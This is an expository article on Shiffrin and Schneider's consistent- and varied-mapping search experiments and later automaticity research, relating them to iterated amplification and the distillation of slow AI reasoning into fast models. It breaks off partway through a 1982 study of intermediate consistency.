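# Consistent and Varied Mapping: When Practice Makes Processing Automatic, and What This Implies for Distilling Deliberation

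## Slow and fast processing in people and in trained models

Consistent mapping and varied mapping are two ways of arranging practice at a search task, and they lead to very different skills. In consistent mapping, a person might look for digits among letters, always responding to digits and never to letters. After some weeks of practice, the digits seem to pop out of the display. In varied mapping, the person looks for letters among other letters, and a D may be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. Search then stays slow and effortful even after thousands of trials. The psychologists Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin reported this contrast in 1977. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers now often make a fast model by training it on answers produced by slow reasoning, and that training is also a kind of practice.

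*Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) includes sample trials that show the difference between consistent and varied mapping. Before each trial, the person reads a memory set, the characters to look for. Then 20 frames flash past, each with two characters in it, and the person reports whether anything from the memory set appeared. A memory-set character that appears in a frame is a target, and the other characters are distractors. In the consistent series, the memory sets are 7 4 8 1, then 2 5 8 3, then 1 7 3 9, then 6 5 8 2, and the distractors are always consonants. In the varied series, the memory sets are M J D G, then C J K H, then G M C H, then J L K F, and the distractors are other consonants. D is the target on the first trial and a distractor on the next three, while L is a distractor on the first three and the target on the fourth.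 The person knows what to look for on every trial, because the memory set has just been on the screen, but varied mapping removes any lasting link between a letter and how to respond to it.

### Controlled and automatic processing

Shiffrin and Schneider explained the contrast by two modes of processing. In their theory, memory is a large web of nodes, most of them inactive at any given moment. Controlled processing is a temporary sequence of activations that a person has to steer by paying attention each time. It is slow and mostly serial, and a person can run only about one such sequence at a time. In a varied-mapping search, the person compares items one after another, so performance suffers as the load grows. The load is the number of items in the memory set multiplied by the number on display, and it was eight in the trials above. Controlled processing is also flexible, because people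 can set it up in a moment, apply it to something they have never met before, and drop it again.

Automatic processing is a sequence that nearly always runs when a particular input appears, without needing attention. The input includes the situation, so a red light can make a driver brake and a pedestrian stop walking. Automatic processes run in parallel, and load hardly affects them. They take a lot of practice to build and are then hard to suppress or change. In *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982) gave handling a fork at dinner as an example of automatic processing, and keeping a telephone number in mind long enough to dial it as an example of controlled processing. They also warned that nearly every task mixes the two. A tennis player runs many automatic processes at once while also making controlled decisions, so people who call a whole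 skill automatic are describing its main component.

Two further parts of the theory matter for the comparison with AI. First, Shiffrin and Schneider assumed that people store in long-term memory what they have attended to, so a person acquires an automatic process by first doing the task in the slow, controlled way. Second, the fast mode is a different process rather than a quicker version of the slow one. With consistent practice, the targets come to attract attention by themselves, and the person no longer searches item by item. On their account, this habit cannot form under varied mapping, because attention that jumps to D helps when D is a target and hurts when it is a distractor on a later trial.

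### System 1 and System 2

Many readers will know a similar contrast as System 1 and System 2. Keith Stanovich introduced these names in 1999 as neutral labels for the two sides of a dozen or so existing theories, and Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made them famous. *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) lists fourteen such pairs of names under the two headings, including Schneider and Shiffrin's automatic and controlled.

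System 1 and automatic processing match only loosely, though. In the research tradition that began in 1977, an automatic process is usually one that used to be controlled. Evans, following the psychologist Steven Sloman, finds this too narrow for the study of reasoning, where an intuition can conflict with a deliberate argument. People can also learn to manage a complex system without ever knowing a rule they could state, so they have no explicit procedure to automate. System 1 therefore includes many processes that did not start out slow and become fast through practice.

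Theorists also disagree about how central automaticity is. Kahneman (2012), in *Two Systems in the Mind*, treats it as the defining feature of fast thinking. The answer to 2 + 2 comes to mind on its own, but you have to work out 17 × 24. In the same talk he calls the two systems "fictitious characters" that don't correspond to separate parts of the brain. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, have dropped the system labels, which suggest exactly two systems, in favor of Type 1 and Type 2 processing. They treat the automatic/controlled contrast as only a typical correlate of this distinction. They define Type 2 processing as needing working memory (the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about) and supporting hypothetical thinking, and Type 1 as running on its own without working memory. This definition of Type 1 resembles two of the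 properties on Shiffrin and Schneider's list, so the disagreement is mostly about whether Type 1 processing must also have the others.

AI researchers use the labels differently, to describe how much computation comes between question and answer, and they disagree about where language models belong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classifies a model that answers at once as System 1 and a model that works step by step as System 2. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, counts language models as System 2 because they generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and reserves System 1 for models that return a decision in one or a few passes. Neither usage depends on how the fast response came about, which is central to the 1977 distinction. A clearer term is *fast policy*, meaning a model that answers directly, without written intermediate steps.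 In machine learning, a policy is whatever maps a situation to an action.

### The amplification and distillation loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way for slow work to train a fast model over and over. They had in mind tasks that no person can do well or even judge well. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where evidence about the long-term results arrives ten years late. Their method, iterated amplification, begins with a person H and a model X that at first answers at random. It then repeats a cycle:

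1. H takes a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H can ask several more, each in the light of the answers so far.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains on the pair of original question and final answer, so that it learns to give that answer directly.
5. The improved X answers the subquestions from then on, which brings harder questions within reach.

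The first three steps are the amplification, because H and several copies of X together do better than one copy of X alone. The fourth is now called distillation, with the amplified system as the teacher and X as the student. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. The model is then trained repeatedly to imitate Amp(M), and each round aims for $M_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_n)$.

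One of the 2018 test tasks shows how the climb works. A permutation $\sigma$ of 64 items is a rule that sends each item to a new place, and the question is where item $x$ ends up after $k$ moves. H knows how to halve the problem:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))$$

with one extra move when the number is odd. H can look up single moves, so questions about two or three moves need no help from X. H answers those correctly and X learns them. Now H can split six moves into three and three and ask X twice. Once X has learned everything up to seven moves, H can reach fifteen. Two more rounds take H to 31 and then to 63, and after training on those answers X handles questions about 63 moves in one go. (In the actual experiments the collecting of answers and the training ran side by side, so there were no clean rounds.) Errors creep in on the way up. The amplified system is slightly less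 accurate at each level than X is one level down, because several subanswers all have to be right, and X is a little less accurate than the system it imitates.

Christiano and colleagues ran five tasks of this sort, and X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. Breaking down the questions took between 6,000 and 24,000 consultations of H per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. A second model learned to imitate H and generated the training data from then on. But H was a hand-written algorithm in all five tasks. The results therefore show that the loop can be stable and efficient when a good decomposition exists, but Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can break down messy real problems.

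The fourth step also discards the subquestions. X trains only on the question and the final answer, so it may reach the answer in an entirely different way from H. In this respect X resembles the practised searcher, who no longer compares items one by one.

### How developers distill slow reasoning today

Training a student on a teacher's output has since become routine, mostly without the repeated loop. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had its reasoning model R1 write around 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and trained a range of smaller models on them (TheSequence, *The Trace Is the Teacher*, 2026). Each solution contained a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, including false starts and corrections. A student trained on these solutions is smaller than its teacher and cheaper to run,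 but it still learns to deliberate at length.

*Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) separates two aims that are both called "distillation". Developers may want to compress deliberate computation into quick behaviour, or they may want a small model to gain from long reasoning as large ones do. Only the first produces a fast policy, and only the first resembles what happens to a person who practises under consistent mapping.

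Training methods have changed as well. When a student model trained only on its teacher's text makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike any it was trained on, and its errors can compound, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt itself, and at every token the training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

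Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, examine a variant in which teacher and student are the same model. Write $x$ for the problem, $y_{<t}$ for the text so far and $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probabilities. The teacher is then

$$\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})$$

where $z$ is extra information such as a reference solution or an error message, which the student does not get. This is close in spirit to the 2018 loop, since a copy of the model with help trains the model without help. The help is of another kind, however. In amplification it consists of further work on the same question, and here it is a fact from outside. It may also do less than its inventors hoped: in one of the two methods that Adhinarta and colleagues tested, the reference solution barely changed the teacher's predictions, and far more of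 the gain came from letting the teacher think at length while the student did not.

In both people and models, slow processing supplies the practice from which fast processing develops. In people, this requires that an item keep its role. Christiano and colleagues set different conditions for their loop. Working with copies of X must improve the answers at least a little, and the training questions must cover the subquestions that come up. In the permutation task, the mapping is consistent as long as X can see the permutation. Without it, the right answer to "where does item 3 land after five moves?" would change from one example to the next. Consistency is harder to achieve for the transit system, because H has to decide how much extra cost better service is worth and which risks are acceptable. Two cities could reasonably make opposite choices between much the same pair of designs.

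If people automate only what is consistent, the same may be true of networks, but this is an argument by analogy with an obvious weakness. In varied mapping, the memory set fully determines the right response on every trial, yet people still do not automate the search. A network that receives the memory set and the display together might learn it without trouble. It is therefore still unclear what kind of consistency a network needs, and thus which parts of a deliberation are consistent enough to train into a fast policy.

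## The 1977 experiments on consistent and varied mapping

Schneider and Shiffrin defined consistency by the role each item plays throughout practice. They called the pool of characters that can ever appear in a memory set the *memory ensemble*. Under consistent mapping (CM), no member of the memory ensemble is ever a distractor. Under varied mapping (VM), memory sets and distractors come from the same pool, which the experimenter divides anew on every trial. You can't tell from one trial which kind of practice a person is getting, because the difference is whether items keep the same role across trials.

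Here are the sample trials from Shiffrin and Schneider in full, with the distractors that went with each memory set:

| Mapping | Trial | Memory set | Distractors | Target shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM | 1 | 7 4 8 1 | K G J C M | 4 |
| CM | 2 | 2 5 8 3 | C H F L D | none |
| CM | 3 | 1 7 3 9 | K G F D M | 7 |
| CM | 4 | 6 5 8 2 | C M J K D | 8 |
| VM | 1 | M J D G | C F H K L | D |
| VM | 2 | C J K H | L G D F M | none |
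| VM | 3 | G M C H | D L F K J | none |
| VM | 4 | J L K F | C D G H M | L |

Each VM trial splits the same nine consonants into four to look for and five to ignore. After only four trials, every consonant has been in both groups, so a person has to read the memory set every time. The memory set changes just as often in the CM series, but digits outside it never appear in the frames, so a person who skips the memory set and responds to any digit will get every trial right.

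### Searching through 20 frames

Schneider and Shiffrin published the work as two papers in 1977, and the first introduced the task. Each trial shows 20 frames without a gap between them, and half of the trials contain a target. Each frame has four positions at the corners of a square, and each position holds either a character or a patch of random dots. The experimenters varied the size of the memory set (1 to 4), the number of characters per frame (1 to 4) and the frame time, which is how long each frame stays on the screen. They plotted the percentage of targets that people detected against frame time for each of twelve conditions. Short frames leave little time to search, so the curves show how much searching a condition requires.

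Load had almost no effect under CM but a large effect under VM, and even the hardest CM condition was easier than the easiest VM condition. With four items in the memory set and two characters per frame, people under CM detected about 92% of the targets when each frame lasted only 120 milliseconds (ms) and the whole trial lasted 2.4 seconds.

The first paper also had a version with a single frame, in which the experimenters measured reaction time. A serial, self-terminating search model fitted the VM results from both versions. In this model, a person takes one item from the memory set, compares it with every character in the frame, switches to the next item, and stops at the first match. Suppose the memory set is M J D G and the frame shows K and D. The person compares M with K and with D, then J with K and with D, then D with K, and finally D with D. That makes six comparisons and two switches.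 If the frame had shown K and F, the person would have made all eight comparisons without finding a match.

The arithmetic is simple. Write $M$ for the size of the memory set, $F$ for the number of characters in the frame, $c$ for the time one comparison takes, $s$ for the time one switch takes, and $a$ for everything else, such as pressing the button. In the simplest form of the model, the average reaction times are

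$$T_{\text{absent}} = a + MFc + (M-1)s$$

$$T_{\text{present}} = a + \frac{MF+1}{2}\,c + \frac{M-1}{2}\,s$$

because a search that finds a target stops, on average, about halfway. Reaction time should therefore rise twice as steeply with load when the target is absent as when it is present. As Schneider and colleagues report, the VM reaction times did exactly this. Under CM, the number of characters in the frame had no effect and the size of the memory set had little. The slopes for present and absent targets were about equal, which is not what a search that stops at the target would produce.

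The slope, which is the extra time for each extra item, measures the contrast. Arthur Fisk and Schneider showed people one to four category names and then two words, and asked whether either word belonged to any of the categories. When a target was present, each extra category added 92 ms under VM and 2 ms under CM. The gap was smaller when people looked for particular words instead of categories, with slopes of 47 ms under VM and 19 ms under CM. So CM slopes are not always close to zero, even after training.

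Practice also affects the slopes differently under CM and VM. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments by M. W. Kristofferson in which people searched their memory for a single displayed item, day after day for a month. Between the first five days and the last five, the slope barely changed under VM, from 36.8 to 36.0 ms per item, but fell from 28 to 19 ms under CM. In Fisk and Schneider's category task, the VM slope dropped by 23% early on and then levelled off. Overall reaction time kept falling under VM too. Schneider and colleagues suppose that the parts of the task that never change were becoming automatic even though the search itself was not.

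Another experiment in the first paper asked people to count the targets in each trial, which could contain zero, one or two. Under VM, people detected two identical targets better than two different ones, and they did worst when the targets appeared in successive frames. Under CM, they detected different targets better than identical ones, and they did worst when both targets appeared in the same frame. If practice only made people search faster, they should have shown the VM pattern with better overall performance. Schneider and Shiffrin therefore took the different pattern as evidence of a different process, and in later experiments they used the two patterns to tell which process people were using.

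### The trouble with digits and letters

An obvious weakness of these results was that only the CM trials set digits against letters, so mapping and category changed together. Digits may just be easy to pick out from letters. Psychology Software Tools, which makes the experiment software E-Prime, distributes a version of the task with only 36 trials. According to its description, a number among letters is already considerably easier to recognize than a letter among other letters. Thirty-six trials are far too few for laboratory training to explain this difference.

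Chow (1986), in *Automatic detection, consistent mapping, and training*, supported this objection with data. Twelve psychology students, in a few half-hour sessions, each looked for one item in displays of one, two or four characters that lasted 20 ms. With digits and angular letters, accuracy (corrected for guessing) fell by about 1 percentage point for each extra character under CM and by almost 5 under VM. Another twelve students looked for round letters among angular ones or the reverse, where no familiar category could help, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points under CM and 4.5 under VM. Targets and distractors also swapped roles between sessions, which should have kept the search from becoming automatic. Chow concluded that differences in shape could explain the flat CM results.

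Schneider and Shiffrin had used frame times of 40 to 120 ms for CM and 120 to 800 ms for VM. Chow also suspected that in the very short frames people had mistaken the patches of dots for characters, so that every display looked equally full and load seemed not to matter. But when Chow tested this by filling the empty positions, the contrast between CM and VM did not change.

The point about shape is harder to dismiss. Hambrick (1998) makes a similar point in *Schneider and Shiffrin (1977)*, noting that the theory does not separate detection learned through training from detection of simple visual features, which may be innate. Either can produce a flat search function, so a flat function alone can't prove that practice has changed anything. The companion paper provided better evidence, because Shiffrin and Schneider followed people through training and then swapped the targets with the distractors.

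### Swapping the targets and the distractors

In their first experiment there, Shiffrin and Schneider dropped the familiar categories and had four new people search for consonants among other consonants. One set was B C D F G H J K L and the other was Q R S T V W X Y Z. Two people looked for letters from the first set and two for letters from the second, and all four knew from the start which letters belonged to which set. The memory set had four items, each frame had two characters, and the frame time was 200 ms, which is too short for controlled search to do well.

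Over the first 1,500 trials, hits rose from just over 50% to about 90%, and false alarms fell from about 12% to about 3%. At first, the participants did about as well as others had done under VM with the same load and frame time (56% hits against 60%), which suggests that everyone starts with controlled search, whatever the mapping. Consistent with this, they reported that they kept repeating the memory set to themselves for about 600 trials and only glanced at it after that. When the experimenters cut the frame time to 120 ms, hits still reached about 82% after another 600 trials. Shiffrin and Schneider estimate that controlled search would have needed 600 to 800 ms per frame to do as well.

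The experimenters then swapped the two sets, told everyone about the swap, and put the frame time back to 200 ms. The new mapping was just as consistent as the old one, but the hit rate fell well below its first-day level. People tried various methods and ended up repeating the memory set to themselves again. They needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, compared with about 900 the first time.

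If practice had merely stopped helping, people would have gone back to where they began. They did worse than that, so the old learning was now getting in the way. Shiffrin and Schneider's explanation is that the old targets, which were now distractors, went on attracting attention, and people compared the wrong letters first. They leave open whether people also had to overcome a habit of passing over the old distractors. A group that switched to characters it had never seen in the task would have helped to settle this, but the experiment had no such group. (With 18 of the 21 consonants already in use, it would have had to use other symbols.)

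This may be the most important result of the series for anyone who hopes to turn slow work into a fast skill. When a mapping changes after people have automated it, they can perform worse than if they had never automated it, even when they know about the change. Networks may not behave the same way, since a developer can retrain or replace them, but an analogy between human practice and distillation has to include this drawback as well as the gain in speed.

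### The same reversal with digits and letters

The next experiment separated the effect of mapping from that of category. Its four participants had already completed about 20,000 trials of practice. In their CM blocks, two had always looked for consonants among digits, and two for digits among consonants. None had ever seen one of their CM targets as a distractor, even in the VM blocks, because those blocks used only characters from the CM distractor set. The experiment then swapped the two categories, so each participant's former targets became distractors and former distractors became targets.

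Before the swap, at 60 ms per frame, people detected both targets on about 80% of the trials that had two. Afterwards they detected both on about 20%, and they hardly recovered over 12 blocks of 132 trials. All of them had predicted that the swap would make no difference, and the difficulty startled and even dismayed them.

Digits looked just as different from letters after the swap as before it, and the participants had known both categories since childhood. If the category difference had made the targets pop out, the swap would not have affected performance. The swap changed only whether the characters' roles matched the ones they had held for 20,000 trials. Shiffrin and Schneider therefore conclude that automatic detection depends on consistent mapping and that a difference in category is not enough.

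The result also answers much of Chow's objection, since the shapes were the same before and after. Chow's students swapped roles between sessions and still produced flat functions, but they had only a few hundred trials of practice before each change. In the consonant experiment, people were still rehearsing the memory set at that stage. Both effects are probably real, with a difference in shape making search easy from the first day and long consistent practice adding a habit of attention that shape cannot explain.

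The VM blocks changed as well. People who had looked for digits among digits now looked for consonants among consonants, and their performance stayed the same. Shiffrin and Schneider's attention account can explain this. Every character in the new blocks was an old CM target, so targets and distractors attracted attention equally, and on average neither gained an advantage. The account thus covers three outcomes: trained items help performance when they are the targets, hurt it when they are the distractors, and make no difference when they are both.

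After the swap, performance at 60 ms per frame was too poor to show how people were searching, so the experimenters lengthened the frames to 120 ms and ran 18 more CM blocks. People then did better than they had under VM at 200 ms per frame. They still had most trouble when targets appeared in successive frames, as in controlled search, but identical targets no longer had an advantage over different ones. Shiffrin and Schneider infer that people had begun to use the categories, deliberately looking for "any digit" or "any letter". This takes one comparison for each character on the screen, regardless of the size of the memory set. Automatic detection had not noticeably returned after 30 blocks.

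### Learning a category without a fixed response

Shiffrin and Schneider tested whether people can learn a category from VM practice alone, and whether search then becomes automatic. They trained four new people for 24 sessions of about an hour each. Each person worked with two sets of eight consonants, one for each condition. In the categorical condition, the set was permanently divided into two groups of four, for example G M F P and C N H D. On each trial one group, chosen at random, supplied the memory set and the other supplied the distractors. In the mixed condition, the grouping was random as well.

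This was still varied mapping, because the letters kept changing roles, but in the categorical condition the same four always changed together.

At first, people found a memory set of four harder than a memory set of two in both conditions. By the end of the VM sessions, that difference had disappeared in the categorical condition, where people also did better than with either set size in the mixed condition. In the mixed condition, a memory set of four remained much harder. People had evidently learned the two groups and could now check once whether each letter belonged to the group they were looking for, instead of comparing it with two or four separate letters. Varied practice can therefore teach people something, provided that some part of the task stays constant, as the grouping did here even though the response varied.

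The search was still controlled. From the 25th session on, the experimenters fixed the roles, so that one group of four always supplied the targets and the other always supplied the distractors. Within four sessions, people were catching both targets on more than 95% of two-target trials in the categorical condition and on more than 90% in the mixed condition. If the categorical search had already been automatic, fixing the roles should not have helped so much, so having learned a category doesn't seem to guarantee automatic detection. Automatic detection doesn't seem to require a category either, because learning one had taken 20 sessions or more, and people in the mixed condition can hardly have done so in four.

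One part of the result did not fit the theory. With fixed roles, two identical targets in the same frame should have become the hardest case, which is the automatic pattern for pairs of targets. Instead, they were still easier than two different targets in the same frame. Shiffrin and Schneider had chosen the groups so that each letter had a lookalike in the other group, and they suggest that people therefore double-checked every automatic detection. This may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and it makes the patterns less useful for telling automatic and controlled processing apart. Chow already doubted that the patterns could do this, because the counting experiments behind them did not vary the load, and the effect of load was supposed to distinguish the two processes.

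If people can speed up a controlled search by regrouping the items, as the categorical condition suggests, some of the gains under consistent mapping might also come from regrouping. The psychologist Patricia Cheng raised this objection in 1985.

### Old targets that people could not ignore

Shiffrin and Schneider had so far only inferred that trained targets attract attention. They then tested this directly by asking people to ignore part of the display. Each frame had four positions, and only the diagonal from upper left to lower right could contain a target. The participants were practised searchers who had taken part in the first paper's counting experiment.

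Under VM, people could ignore the irrelevant diagonal very well. They detected about 80% of targets when each frame had two characters and 63% when it had four, all of them relevant. When the frame had four characters but only two were on the relevant diagonal, they again detected about 80%, so the two irrelevant letters did not lower detection. Even an item from the current memory set had no effect on the irrelevant diagonal unless it differed from the real target and came exactly one frame earlier, in which case it lowered detection by 11 percentage points.

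In the decisive version, people did a VM search on the relevant diagonal, say for consonants among consonants. Now and then one of their old CM targets, in this case a digit, appeared on the diagonal they were ignoring. The digit could not possibly be a target. It was in the wrong place and in the wrong category, and the experimenters had told people to ignore that diagonal. Detection of the real target changed as follows:

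| Old CM target on the ignored diagonal | Real targets detected |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| One frame before the real target | 82% |
| In the same frame | 62% |
| One frame after the real target | 77% |

So a digit that people knew to be irrelevant reduced their detections by more than a fifth if it appeared at the same moment as the target. The interruption was brief, since people detected a target in the next frame, 200 ms later, almost as well as usual. It also began quickly enough to disturb the search for a target in the previous frame.

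In these results, attention moved to the old targets automatically, but a controlled decision about how to respond still followed. When there was no real target, the false alarm rate was 4% with or without a digit on the ignored diagonal, so the old targets did not make people press the button by mistake more often. This differs from the better-known Stroop task, in which people have to name the color of the ink while the printed word spells another color. In the Stroop task, the word and the ink call for different answers, so the conflict could arise as late as the response. In Shiffrin and Schneider's experiment, the digit and the real target had always called for the same response, so lost searching time is the more likely explanation.

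The digit was also the only digit in view, and a character unlike the others might attract some attention without any training. No condition tested this by showing people an equally distinctive but untrained character. The consonant experiment partly addresses this problem, because the distractors that interfered there were letters among other letters, and only training set them apart.

Distraction could also impair CM search. When a target appeared on the relevant diagonal and an identical one appeared on the other diagonal in the same frame, detection fell by about 4 points. The effect seemed to shrink over four sessions. Shiffrin and Schneider wonder whether people were starting to learn a second automatic habit of attending only to the relevant diagonal, which never changed. They also concede that "automatic" may be slightly too strong, because George Sperling had reported results in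 which people kept some control over CM search. They consider "systemic" more accurate but less descriptive.

After CM training with letters, participants reported that the target letters jumped out of the page when they read outside the laboratory, even though the experiments had used only capitals. One participant found this so distracting that they avoided reading for an hour or more after a session.

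### How long the skill lasts

A habit that takes thousands of trials to reverse also seems, on the whole, to last without use. *Retention of Trained Performance in Consistent Mapping Search after Extended Delay* (1992) describes tests up to a year after extensive CM practice. People had lost none of their ability to compare a display with several items in memory, and very little of their ability to search a display. Most of the decline came in tasks that combined the two, with several items to remember and several to look through.

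Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021), in *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, report a much longer interval. In 1998 and 1999 Denis Cousineau, one of the paper's authors, spent 74 one-hour sessions searching for unfamiliar shapes, circles with four spokes pointing outward. Four of the shapes were always targets and four were always distractors. When he returned to the task 22 years later, he had seen the shapes a few times while preparing publications but had not practised searching for them. His search slopes started close to their final level from 1999. His overall reaction times had slipped to about their level in the 12th session, but they soon recovered.

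Cousineau then trained on new shapes of the same kind. He had to learn to search for these afresh, although he did better than he had as a beginner. The old skill was therefore largely tied to the particular shapes, and only part of it came from general experience with the task. These results come from one person who knew the purpose of the test, so they can't show how typical such retention is.

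People can also retain a skill well without strict CM, though. Cooke, Durso and Schvaneveldt (1994), in *Retention of Skilled Search after Nine Years*, retested people on two tasks after nine years without practice. In one, they looked for any of six letters that had always been targets. In the other, they picked out the largest of two to four digits displayed, so a 6 was the target next to a 3 and a distractor next to an 8. People had lost no search speed per item in either task and only a little overall speed, and their savings were the same in both. By the 1977 definition, the digits from 4 to 8 had a varied mapping, but the rule for choosing the target was the same on every trial because the order of the digits never changes.

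## What counts as automatic and how much consistency it takes

Shiffrin and Schneider recognized automatic processing by several signs at once, including flat slopes, old targets that people could not ignore, and habits that took thousands of trials to undo. These and other signs make up the usual list of marks of an automatic process:

- It is fast.
- Load hardly affects it.
- People can carry it out alongside a second task without doing worse at either.
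- It starts when its stimulus appears, whether or not the person wants it to.
- It resists change, so instructions and good intentions do not stop it.

Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, reviews the evidence and finds that these features do not always occur together, so a researcher cannot test for one and infer the rest. Theorists also disagree about which features belong on the list. Shiffrin later emphasized that automatic processes need little attention, Posner and Snyder emphasized that people cannot control them, and Bargh included both, along with speed and lack of awareness. Moors therefore advises anyone who calls a process automatic to say which feature they mean.

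### Marks that come apart

People can become faster at a task without becoming insensitive to load. In the category-search task under varied mapping, overall reaction times kept falling long after the extra time needed for each added category had levelled off.

In *Automation Information Processing and High Performance Skills*, a report for the US Air Force, Fisk, Hodge and colleagues (1992) gave people 6,720 trials of consistent practice. One group practised memory search, in which the load comes from the number of items to remember, and another practised visual search, in which it comes from the number of items on display. Some people then switched tasks but kept the same targets. People who had practised memory search and stayed with it took 447 ms per response, but those who switched to visual search took 668 ms, compared with 538 ms for people who had practised visual search throughout.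 People who switched from visual search to memory search took 434 ms, about as long as those who had practised memory search throughout. Fisk and colleagues conclude that practising memory search had done little or nothing to make the targets attract attention. Although both groups had responded consistently to the same items, only the visual search group had acquired the habit that Shiffrin and Schneider described.

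*Action Field Theory* (Yamaguchi, 2025) collects evidence that reading the word while trying to name its ink color, as in the Stroop task, depends on attention and on what the person is trying to do, even though it is the textbook example of a process that people cannot stop. Adding a neutral word to the display reduces how much the colored word interferes with naming the color. In an experiment by Bauer and Besner, two groups saw the same colored words and pressed the same keys for the same colors. Stroop interference appeared in the group that had to classify each color as red or green, but not in the group that had to judge whether red was present.

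In 1983, McClain reversed the usual direction of interference. People heard the word "high" or "low" in a high or low voice. A conflicting word interfered when they named the voice's pitch, but not when they hummed it. A conflicting voice interfered when they hummed the pitch that the word named, but not when they said the word. How much the word interfered therefore depended on how well it matched the kind of response people were preparing. Reading can thus be unwanted and hard to suppress while still depending on a person's intentions.

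Moors explains such cases by treating the marks as conditions under which a process can run. Every process needs an input of sufficient quality, which depends on the time available, the attention given to the stimulus and the stimulus's intensity. More of one can make up for less of another. On this view, a process that needs no attention when the stimulus is bright may need some when it is faint, so "automatic" describes a process under particular conditions.

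### Pop-out and faster searching

Some targets stand out without any practice. *On Automaticity and Control*, an essay on a philosophy blog, gives the example of a friend in a neon pink jacket, whom you notice at once, whereas you have to scan deliberately for a friend whose clothes blend into the surroundings. Moors cites experiments in which people found targets defined by color, size, motion or orientation just as quickly when there were more distractors. Researchers dispute whether the stimulus alone can produce this effect, because the experimenters had often told people to look for something unusual, but the effect did not require thousands of training trials.

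Experimenters can tell innate pop-out from a learned skill by measuring performance before practice, by giving the same item different roles for different people, or by swapping the roles after practice, as Shiffrin and Schneider did.

Controlled search that has merely become faster is harder to rule out. Suppose practice cut the time for one comparison from 40 ms to 10 ms. The slope would fall by three quarters and might look nearly flat, but the person would still be comparing items one at a time, and each comparison would need attention. A second task that takes up attention should therefore disrupt controlled search but not automatic search.

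### The dual-task test

*The Role of Spatial Consistency in Dual-Task Detection* (Hill, 2010) describes a test of this kind that Gordon Logan used in 1979. People memorized eight digits in order. A letter then appeared, and they pressed the key that went with it before recalling the digits. Depending on the trial, they had to know two, four or eight letter-key pairs. They also did the letter task on its own.

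At first, people responded more slowly when there were more pairs to know and when they were holding digits in mind, and each of these made the other worse. A simple way to write this is

$$T = a + bn + dD + enD$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, and $D$ is 1 when the person is holding digits and 0 otherwise. The last term represents the interaction. If $e$ is above zero, each extra pair costs more time while the person is holding digits, which suggests that both tasks are drawing on the same limited attention.

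After six days of practice with the same keys, the effect of extra pairs ($b$) had shrunk and the interaction ($e$) had disappeared. On the seventh day, Logan assigned new keys to the letters. People slowed down and the interaction returned. In a second experiment, the keys varied throughout, and seven days of practice did not reduce the interaction. Practice at doing two tasks together therefore reduced the interaction only when each letter kept the same key.

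Hill notes that even after consistent practice, people still responded more slowly while holding digits in memory, so $d$ stayed above zero. By the strict criterion that doing the two tasks together must impair neither, Logan's letter task did not become automatic.

One of Schneider and Fisk's two 1982 studies came closer to meeting this criterion. Hill reports that people searched quickly changing displays for a VM target and a CM target at the same time. When told to give priority to the VM search, they detected VM targets only 3% worse and CM targets 1% worse than when they did each search alone, and neither loss was statistically significant. When they gave priority to the CM search, VM detection showed a 52% deficit, and three of the four participants were guessing. When both searches were VM, accuracy fell from 66% to 44%. So people could add an automatic search to a controlled one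 with almost no loss of accuracy, but only if they gave priority to the controlled search.

Hill and Schneider later failed to get the same result with a similar task. None of their participants learned to combine a CM and a VM search without loss, despite long practice and instructions to protect the VM search. Some participants' VM detection declined with practice. People had, however, succeeded in combining two CM searches.

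Hill suspected that two differences between the tasks mattered. In 1982, all the distractors came from the VM set, so when the VM search was for letters, any digit on the screen had to be a target and might pop out. In the later task, people had to tell digit targets from digit distractors. The 1982 targets could also appear anywhere, whereas each search in the later task had its own positions, so practice on one search alone taught people to attend to only half of the display. Hill's four experiments suggest that both differences did matter. The small performance loss in 1982 may therefore be partly due to an easy contrast between digits and letters.

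### Letters that were sometimes distractors

All these studies compared consistent mapping with varied mapping but tested nothing in between. Schneider and Fisk (1982), in *Degree of consistent training*, tested intermediate levels of consistency by letting some targets appear as distractors more often than others. Their nine student participants looked for one letter at a time in a series of 12 frames. Each frame showed four letters for 80 ms and then a pattern of dots for 30 ms. The target appeared once, and participants pressed one of four buttons to show where. If they missed it, they had to guess, so Schneider and Fisk corrected the scores for guessing. A corrected score of zero means chance performance.

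Each block of practice had 85 trials. One letter was the target on 10 trials and never a distractor, which Schneider and Fisk call the 10:0 condition. Three other letters were also targets on 10 trials each, but were distractors on 5, 10 and 20 other trials respectively (10:5, 10:10 and 10:20). The remaining five letters formed the VM condition, and each was a target on 9 trials and a distractor on 61 (9:61). Schneider and Fisk chose letters that were about equally easy to confuse and varied their roles across participants, which rules out the objection that the consistent targets had more distinctive shapes.

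The participants completed 6,720 trials in ten sessions. After every 12 blocks of practice, they did a test block in which the 10:0 to 10:20 letters appeared only as targets. By the end, each of these letters had been a target 840 times.

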